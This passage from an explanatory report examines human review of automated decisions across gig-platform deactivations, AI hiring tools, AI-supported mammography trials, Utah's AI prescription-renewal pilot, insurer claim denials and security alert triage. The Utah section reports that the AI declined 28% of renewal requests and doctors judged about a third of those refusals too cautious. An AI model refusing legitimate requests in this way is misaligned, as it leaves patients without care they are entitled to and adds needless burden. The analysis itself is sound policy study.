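The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. If staff had spent an hour on each of those drivers, the reviews would have taken only 126 hours across Europe. Reviewers could have asked why the ratings were low. Some passengers may mark a driver down because of an accent or a traffic jam, which an average score does not show.

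The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025 and did not try to measure the drivers' losses. A court could agree that Uber broke the law and still reduce the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

The decision also bears on the case of the courier whose account a platform locked for a weekend, where it was unclear how serious the effect was. The Dutch authority counted even Uber's temporary deactivations as significant, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money. If the courts uphold this view, platforms will find it hard to defend automatic suspensions on the grounds that they were short.

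There is some evidence that many deactivations are mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and a platform may have had good grounds for suspicion at the time. But some of the workers who were never cleared may also have been innocent.

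### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It also protects self-employed workers, whom Colorado's Act leaves out. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

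Article 10 doesn't define how much the human has to do. If a platform hired someone to click "suspend" 200 times a day, the courts would have to decide whether a person had taken those decisions. Other parts of the directive make such token review harder. The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. Platforms must give workers written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect, and must reply in writing within two weeks if a worker asks for a review. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives involved.

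A ban on automatic suspension would require platforms to keep staff on duty day and night. If a passenger reports that a driver has just assaulted her, the platform should block him within minutes, and Article 10 contains no exception for emergencies. Constant staffing seems a reasonable requirement for a large company, since someone has to read the passenger's report anyway.

The directive does less for applicants. Before selection starts, a platform must tell them which automated systems it uses, what data those systems consider and how much weight the main factors carry. The systems may not process data about applicants' emotional state or infer their ethnic origin, health or religion. But the rule that a human must decide refers to people who already perform platform work. A courier is therefore entitled to a human decision before losing an account, while a first-time applicant whom the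 software rejects probably has to rely on the GDPR.

All but four member states missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli write that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, points to Lithuania as the fourth. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Because a directive is addressed to governments, a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce it against a private company until Germany passes its own law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, as it did when Germany was late with rules on whistleblowers, but a fine does not restore a worker's closed account.

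### The 2027 enforcement action on recruitment

Unlike the drivers, who complained because they knew what had happened to them, job applicants rarely know, so regulators have to look for unlawful rejections themselves. In November 2026, the Board chose automated decisions in recruitment for its next coordinated enforcement action, as it announced in *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* (2026). National authorities will examine how employers use automated screening tools, including AI tools. They will look at the right not to face a solely automated decision and the related right of access, which lets people ask for the data an organisation holds about them.

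The action will start during 2027, and each national authority can choose whether to take part. It creates no new duties for employers. It may be most useful for establishing facts, since investigators can ask for logs that an applicant would never see. They could check, for example, whether anyone opened the files of rejected candidates or whether a recruiter approved several hundred rejections with one click.

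Spain's data protection agency told one company that an AI tool for screening applications needs risk checks and real human review before use, according to Rijo (2026) in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*. Since October, Spanish employers have also had to tell each worker in writing when automated systems help decide matters such as pay, promotion or dismissal.

### Following a biased recommendation

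A recruiter who looks at each candidate may still repeat the software's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, whose names and memberships of student or community groups indicated their ethnicity. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly the AI favoured one group.

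Participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the bias even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. Taking an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, had a small effect compared with the AI. Participants who took the test first could be 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

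The participants were choosing between invented candidates and did not have to work with the person they picked, so real recruiters might take more care, or they might take less because they have hundreds of files to get through. The participants showed no bias when they worked alone. If an employer adds a human to remove the software's bias, the human may become biased too, unless they judge the candidate before seeing the recommendation and the employer keeps that first judgement.

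### The employers' case for automation

Employers can answer that the usual alternative is a tired recruiter skimming CVs at the end of the day. Software applies the same criteria to every CV, regardless of hunger or old school ties, and can give applicants an answer within hours. CVs are also a poor basis for human judgement. *Better Together* (2025) cites research in which 60% of job seekers admitted claiming sought-after skills they lacked.

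The best evidence for the employers comes from interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a human, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

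The recruiters do not seem to have simply become more lenient. The number of people who started work and stayed for at least a month rose by 18%, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews. The extra time cost money and may also account for some of the better results. The trial covered one firm, one labour market and one kind of job.

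*Better Together* describes experiments in which some recruiters saw only CVs and CV scores, while others also saw a report on an AI-led interview. Those who saw the report chose candidates who had weaker CV scores but showed stronger skills in the interview. This could help somebody like Marta, who could explain what her job in the hospital's stores involved. But the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the applicants invited to it finished it. Those who didn't finish may have included parents with no quiet half-hour and people with poor internet connections. A check of recruiters' rejections would miss them because no recruiter had rejected them.

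In both studies, AI gathered information and people made the choice. The studies are good evidence for AI interviews, but they do not support letting software reject applicants by itself. Castleman and colleagues' test of CV screening is more relevant to automatic rejection. In that test, the best model nearly always recognised the stronger CV. A company could reasonably conclude that such a model makes fewer mistakes than its recruiters.

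The argument from consistency is weaker than the argument from accuracy. Ten rushed recruiters will make different mistakes, so one of them might spot what Marta did at the hospital, whereas a single program will misread every hospital applicant in the same way at every employer that uses it. Consistency makes such a fault easier to repair once somebody has found it, since one correction helps everyone, but finding it can take a lot of data. The review describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service, covering 2017 to 2022. The groups fared equally overall, but there were differences by age, by salary level and among people who belonged to more than one group. The audit could not separate the effects of the software from those of the staff.

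### A rule for one vacancy with 1,000 applicants

Suppose Marta's retailer now advertises one job for an experienced planner and receives 1,000 applications. The software proposes to reject 900 applicants and puts the other 100 forward to recruiters, who will choose ten to interview. With only one job, the retailer has to turn down many people who could do it well. A rejection therefore counts as wrong here if the applicant was stronger than the weakest of the 100 put forward.

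All the figures below are invented or follow from invented ones, but the rule could work like this:

1. Before applications open, the hiring manager writes down what the job requires and which answers will end an application. Applicants can check and correct those answers.
2. The software may put people forward, but it has no permission to send a rejection.
3. A recruiter reads the original CV of each of the 900 without seeing a score, and decides. No recruiter reads more than 60 files a day.
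4. Before any rejection goes out, two other recruiters independently reread a random sample of the rejected files, mixed with some successful ones so that they cannot guess the earlier decision. A third settles disagreements.
5. If they find a wrong rejection, the retailer looks for the cause, rereads every file that it could have affected and draws a new sample.

At five minutes a file, the third step takes 75 hours, or one working week for three recruiters. At the earlier price of £6 per review, it costs £5,400.

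The size of the sample depends on how many wrong rejections the retailer wants to rule out. If 45 of the 900 rejections are wrong, a file drawn at random has a 95% chance of being a correct rejection. The chance of drawing 57 correct ones in a row is then about 0.95 to the power of 57, or roughly 5%. So if the recruiters reread 57 randomly drawn files and find nothing wrong, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 45 of the rejections are wrong. Ruling out a smaller number of wrong rejections requires a larger sample.

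| Wrong rejections to rule out | Files to sample | Time for two readers |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or more (5%) | 57 | 9.5 hours |
| 18 or more (2%) | 137 | 23 hours |
| 9 or more (1%) | 254 | 42 hours |

These numbers hold only if the readers recognise every wrong rejection they see. If they recognise only 60%, the sample must grow from 57 to nearly 100.

A retailer that has read all 900 files needs to sample only 57, because the sample only has to check the recruiters' work. A retailer that skips the third step and trusts the software should sample at least 137 files, and read all 900 if it finds a single wrong rejection. Even if only nine rejections in the pile were wrong, a sample of 137 would include at least one of them more than three-quarters of the time. But it would leave most applicants without a human decision, since each has only a 15% chance of being sampled. Aiming for the 1% limit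 makes little sense for this retailer, because reading 254 files twice takes more than half as long as reading all 900 once.

If 75 hours is too much for one vacancy, the retailer could draw 300 applications at random, have recruiters read all of them, and tell the other 700 applicants that they were not drawn. It would probably miss some of the best candidates, but everyone would have the same chance of a careful reading, and those 700 would not think a recruiter had found them unsuitable.

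The sample is too small to reveal discrimination. If a tenth of the rejected applicants come from one ethnic group, a sample of 57 will include about six of them. The retailer should compare the software's proposals between groups for all 1,000 applicants, as far as it lawfully holds the data. It should then do the same with the recruiters' decisions to see whether their review narrowed or widened any gap.

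## Diagnosis, treatment and insurance coverage

European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, the X-ray that checks women for breast cancer. Radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Many countries also have too few breast radiologists. Screening programmes therefore want to know which scans need a second reader, and whether some need no reader at all.

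### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish screening sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan, as in ordinary double reading.

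The score differs somewhat from the confidence threshold in Marta's workflow because it expressed how likely the woman was to have cancer, not how likely the software was to be right. The second reader therefore reviewed the group of scans with the most cancers rather than the scans the software was most likely to get wrong.

The radiologists saw the score for every scan. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks. Only they could recall a woman for more tests. They were instructed to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

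An interim analysis of about 80,000 women shows how unevenly the cancers were spread across the scores in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

At that point, the AI group had needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the other group's 83,231. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but at 50 scans an hour the difference would be 4.6 months of work for one radiologist.

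The saving did not lead to more missed cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 338 cancers in the AI group over the whole trial and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. Interval cancers are those found after a clear scan and before the next round of screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

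Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that screening caught. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers, so screening caught 338 of 420, or 80.5%. The other group had about 93, so screening caught 262 of 355, or 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Interval cancers are the stricter test, because a cancer that screening missed can grow for months before anyone finds it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more of them in the AI group. The result was compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

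Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced years later, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. AI screening found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 without AI. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. This is reassuring but does not rule out overdiagnosis.

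#### What the trial tested

The trial is good evidence that a hospital can give some scans less human attention than others without missing more cancers. It does not show what would happen without radiologists, because a radiologist read every scan. It also does not show which part of the AI's help mattered, because the triage, the visible scores and the marks were tested together.

Lång and colleagues openly designed the procedure to use automation bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists slower to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them slower to dismiss a real cancer. The same deference did harm in the heart-sound trial because the AI was failing, but the AI in this trial was good, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Lång and colleagues took this as a sign that the scores had not misled the radiologists, but the false-positive rate does not include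 cancers that radiologists missed because of a low score. The later count of interval cancers is better evidence of those misses. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much over time.

All the readings took place at one hospital unit, with one brand of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A clinic with junior staff could get different results.

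### Scans that no radiologist reads

Researchers at Google had already proposed letting software decide some scans alone. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that chooses between an AI's reading and a clinician's. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis from a few hundred past cases to estimate at which scores the AI was right more often than the clinicians. It typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician in between.

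On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual readers without missing any more cancers, and clinicians would have had to read only a third of the cases. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it beat both the AI and the clinicians when paired with three of the five commercial AI products tested. But CoDoC never ran in a clinic. The clinicians' opinions came from old records, and doctors who received only the ambiguous scans might read them better or worse than they would in the normal mix. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical.

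Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tried a similar idea on women who came for screening in Córdoba, Spain. They processed each of 31,301 scans in two ways. In one, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the other, the software cleared the scan by itself if it scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed results:

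| | Two radiologists | AI clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found more cancers with about a third of the work, but recalled more women than the trial's limit allowed. The trial could not compare interval cancers, the most informative measure in Sweden, because every woman went through both strategies.

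The radiologists found cancer in 11 of the 19,917 scans that the software cleared. Finding them took nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. At 50 scans an hour, that is more than 70 hours of work per cancer. Since the AI strategy also found 54 cancers that ordinary reading missed, a hospital could well do more good by spending those hours elsewhere. By the threshold formula, the case for review is weak here, even though missing a cancer is very harmful, because the software wrongly cleared so few scans.

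The entitlement argument is harder to satisfy. Without the second strategy, those 11 women would have received a normal result on a scan that nobody had looked at. Unless the hospital told them that, it would have been a silent decision. A rule that lets software approve but not refuse would not have protected them either, because "normal" looks like the favourable outcome. In screening, a wrong "normal" is also the most dangerous mistake. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who want programmes to weigh the ethics of relying on AI for the first reading.

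A hospital also cannot copy another country's cut-off and expect the same workload. The same version of the software gave a score of 1 to 7 to about 76% of the Swedish scans and 64% of the Spanish ones.

A less drastic option than clearing scans unread is to let AI replace one of the two readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI with the first human reader at five screening services. AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human 7.54, but AI would have recalled 6.5% of women and the human 5.5%. Another option is to have the software check the radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result. Senior radiologists looked again if the first two had cleared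 a woman whom the AI would have recalled. This keeps the first judgements independent of the AI but adds work.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to withdraw human review in stages. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it would not intervene.

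Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a system in which a patient proves their identity with a selfie and photo ID, and a chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in their medical history. If the AI finds the prescription ineligible, the patient can have a free video call with a doctor. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and these limits work like a sensitive category.

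The agreement has three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. According to Healthesystems, this phase covers the first 250 patients, and in the second, all renewals for the next 1,000 patients are checked after the fact. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

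Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Before the launch, Doctronic's data had shown its AI agreeing with doctors in more than 99% of cases. In the first five months of the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor could approve a renewal that the first had not, but nobody rechecked the ones that the first had approved.

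The AI declined to renew 28% of requests, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. A lower threshold for approval could also let through more wrong renewals, which are much more serious than unnecessary refusals. They could keep a patient on a drug that is damaging their kidneys, while a patient refused unnecessarily only needs a video call.

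The doctors who supplied these figures work for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But a doctor had authorised every prescription, so this is little evidence of what the AI would do alone. Even if doctors had checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or 120 in every 10,000.

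In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, demanded that the state suspend it immediately. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal is a clinical judgement, because a patient may have new side effects or an overdue blood test. A chatbot can ask about both, but a patient may not know that a test is overdue. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. They compared the AI with doctors who routinely renew prescriptions, often with incomplete information. That comparison is fair for the error argument, provided that somebody measures how often the AI and the doctors make mistakes.

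*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has meanwhile added pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to take part.

#### Utah's draft definition of review

On 24 November 2026, the state published a draft bill on AI in healthcare. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. It lists five things that do not count:

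- checking a sample of outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or that no box on a form is blank, and nothing more
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information

By this definition, the Swedish radiologists reviewed every scan, but the second and third phases of Utah's own pilot would involve no meaningful review. The draft would allow systems without meaningful review only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Doctronic's, and whoever controls such a system could face a malpractice claim as if they were a healthcare provider.

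The draft creates a presumption in favour of clinicians who act on a wrong output if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A jury might still have to decide what a reasonable clinician would have noticed. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but the share fell to 48.8% if participants learned that half the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second experiment, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Doctors therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to record a first judgement before they see the output.

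### Cigna's bulk denials

Insurance reviewers may have much less information than a radiologist, who can look at the scan under review. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US insurer Cigna used to check claims for certain tests and procedures. The software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test acceptable. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign off a whole batch of denials without opening any patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

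At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, whereas at five minutes per claim they would have taken 25,000. One of the patients was a doctor, Nick van Terheyden, whose physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was medically unnecessary. An outside reviewer later reversed the decision.

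Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology that matched codes without AI. It said that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody was denied treatment, since the check came afterwards. The lack of AI makes little difference to the patient, because a fixed list can be as wrong about an individual as a language model. Patients did get their treatment, but they may have to pay for it themselves.

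Cigna issued these denials as medical judgements. State insurance rules generally expect a doctor who makes such a judgement to consider the patient's case, and a diagnosis code can omit the symptom that made the test sensible. Cigna could make a better argument for using its list where a policy plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, because a doctor who reads the file may then have nothing to decide, as with the taxi licence that the law revokes after three convictions.

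Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna's denials were unlawful.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth dispute concerns care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate, from records of earlier patients, how long a patient would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Many of the patients had Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, which is the US public insurance for older and disabled people.

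Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to a lawsuit that his family and others filed in November 2023, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. His family paid for about a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used an AI program to override doctors. They infer that the program has a very high error rate from how often appeals succeeded. That inference is shaky, because the patients who appeal may be those with the strongest cases.

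UnitedHealth says that physicians, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need. However, the news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If that is right, even an employee with full access to a patient's records had little freedom to act on them.

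In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs pursue one for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court could therefore consider whether the company had kept that promise, without first deciding how the law applies to algorithms.

### Reviewers in the two settings

Insurance review and breast screening both put a qualified doctor at the end of an automated workflow. The reported conditions at Cigna were nevertheless very different from those in the Swedish trial:

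| | Swedish screening | Cigna's PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer has | The scan, the risk score and any marks | A batch of mismatched codes, with the files unopened |
| Time per case | About 72 seconds, at 50 scans an hour | 1.2 seconds |
| How a mistake comes to light | A cancer registry records later diagnoses | The patient has to challenge it |
| Who benefits from a refusal | Nobody | The insurer saves the payment |

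The evidence a reviewer sees matters more than an extra minute of review. A claims reviewer who spent 72 seconds on the same two codes would learn nothing new about van Terheyden's bones. The registry matters just as much, because researchers used it to count the cancers that radiologists had missed. An insurer that hears only from patients who complain cannot estimate its error rate this way.

### Laws that reserve denials to clinicians

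California's *SB 1120*, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue to deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

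The duty to consider the individual case matters most because licensed doctors also signed Cigna's denials, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them. The Act sets no minimum time per case and does not apply to many employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules.

Among other states, Arizona requires the medical director to exercise independent judgement and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas goes further and forbids the use of an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Some rules have a similar effect without mentioning AI, such as one described in the *State AI health tracker* that requires a clinical peer reviewer for every adverse decision. By June 2026, legislators in 34 states had introduced 250 bills on AI in healthcare that year, some on human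 review of coverage, according to an American Medical Association count in RSM's *Health care industry trend watch* (2026).

The federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help make a coverage decision but must base the decision on the individual patient. A predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care.

Insurers argue that checking requests in advance protects patients from useless or harmful treatment and keeps premiums down, and that automation gets most requests approved faster. Laws like California's restrict only refusals, so automation can still speed up approvals. But these laws make refusals slower and more expensive, and an insurer may respond by approving some treatments that do no good.

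### Medicare's WISeR model

The US government adopted the same one-sided rule when it brought AI into traditional Medicare. Software may help approve a request for a service, but a licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay. The program, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. The program excludes emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

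Critics mainly object that the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. For example, a company with a 15% share would earn $1,200 if its clinician refused a doctor's request for an $8,000 procedure, and nothing if the clinician approved it. The clinician may have the file, the expertise and plenty of time, but still works for an employer that profits from refusals.

Medicare responds that it adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' decisions and audits their work, and that doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The audits are the most promising of these safeguards, if the auditors pick refusals at random and judge the patient's record before they see the company's decision. Resubmission helps only patients whose doctors have time to keep trying.

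## Fraud blocks, face matching and security alerts

Medicare keeps emergency care out of WISeR because some patients cannot wait for a reviewer. Security teams and banks face the same problem every day, because an intruder may copy a company's files, or stolen money may leave a customer's account for good, before an analyst reviews the alert. Police usually have more time to check a suspect identified by face-matching software, because the crime may be months old.

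The workflows also differ in who suffers when the software is wrong:

| Action | Who bears a false positive | Cost of waiting for a person | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer or lock an employee's login | The employee and the employer | An intruder may reach other machines | Nearly everything, unless the computer was doing urgent work |
| Block a payment | The customer | The money may be gone | The payment can go out later, perhaps after a deadline |
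| Close a customer's account | The customer | Little, if payments are already on hold | Some of it, after salary and bills have moved elsewhere |
| Stop or arrest someone after a face match | Someone who may have no link to the case | Little for an old crime, a lot if someone is in danger | The person can go free but cannot get the time back |

An employer loses working time when it locks out its own staff, so it has a reason to limit false alarms. A bank loses little when it blocks an honest customer, and a police force may lose nothing when it misidentifies someone, unless that person sues.

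### 100,000 events and ten attacks

Suppose a company's software examines 100,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are attacks. The software flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 99,990 harmless events | 999.9 | 98,990.1 |

If 10 of every 100,000 events are attacks, software that classifies 99% of events correctly gives analysts about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones. An alert then has about a 1% chance of being real (9.9 divided by 1,009.8). Overlooking how rarely attacks occur is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described as a basic obstacle to intrusion detection. Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

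The same arithmetic can make a confidence score misleading. If the developers calibrated the score on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, 99% of the flagged events in their test were attacks. The score would still be 99% at this company, where 1% of flagged events are attacks.

Real ratios can be worse. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million alerts from one security operations centre over four years. Its analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of alerts were associated with successful attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts. In 49% of alerts, the detection rule had correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Better pattern-matching alone will not remove those alerts, because someone has to know what is normal in that organisation.

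### The reversible hold

In a reversible hold, the software acts at once but only for a limited time, and a person must then confirm the action or release it. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, D the damage a real threat would do while waiting for a reviewer, and F the harm that the hold does to an innocent person. Someone reviews the case either way, so the cost of review cancels out. Holding first is better than waiting when

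pD > (1 − p)F, which means **p > F/(F + D)**.

With invented costs, the three workflows need very different levels of evidence:

| Action before review | Damage from waiting (D) | Harm to an innocent person (F) | Evidence needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop for two hours | £50,000 | £100 | 0.2% |
| Hold a £500 payment for a day | £500 | £25 | 4.8% |
| Arrest someone over a months-old fraud | £500 | £50,000 | 99% |

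An alert with a 1% chance of being real justifies isolating the laptop but not holding the payment. The table includes the arrest only for comparison, because an arrest is not a reversible hold and the law requires evidence against the person whatever the costs. F also changes with the circumstances. Isolating a computer that nurses use to check drug doses could do far more than £100 of harm.

The effect of a hold depends heavily on what happens if nobody reviews the case in time. If the hold lapses, any longer restriction needs a reviewer's approval, which makes the reviewer a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms, but a real attack may resume. If the hold continues until a reviewer lifts it, the reviewer is only a "switch", and a customer could remain locked out because an employee was on holiday. A bank could let holds on customers lapse and prevent the software from renewing them without new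 evidence. A company could keep a suspicious laptop isolated but have an analyst review the case before the deadline. Even short holds need this care, since the Dutch authority counted Uber's temporary suspensions as serious.

Holds also require enough reviewers. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, the 1,010 alerts in the example take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Five analysts could review 240 of them that day. The other 770 holds would lapse or continue without review, so the company should place only as many holds as its analysts can check.

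### Alert overload and automated triage

Analysts with too many alerts cope in ways that can make them miss a real attack. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list blanket rules that suppress whole types of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity score that a tool assigns.

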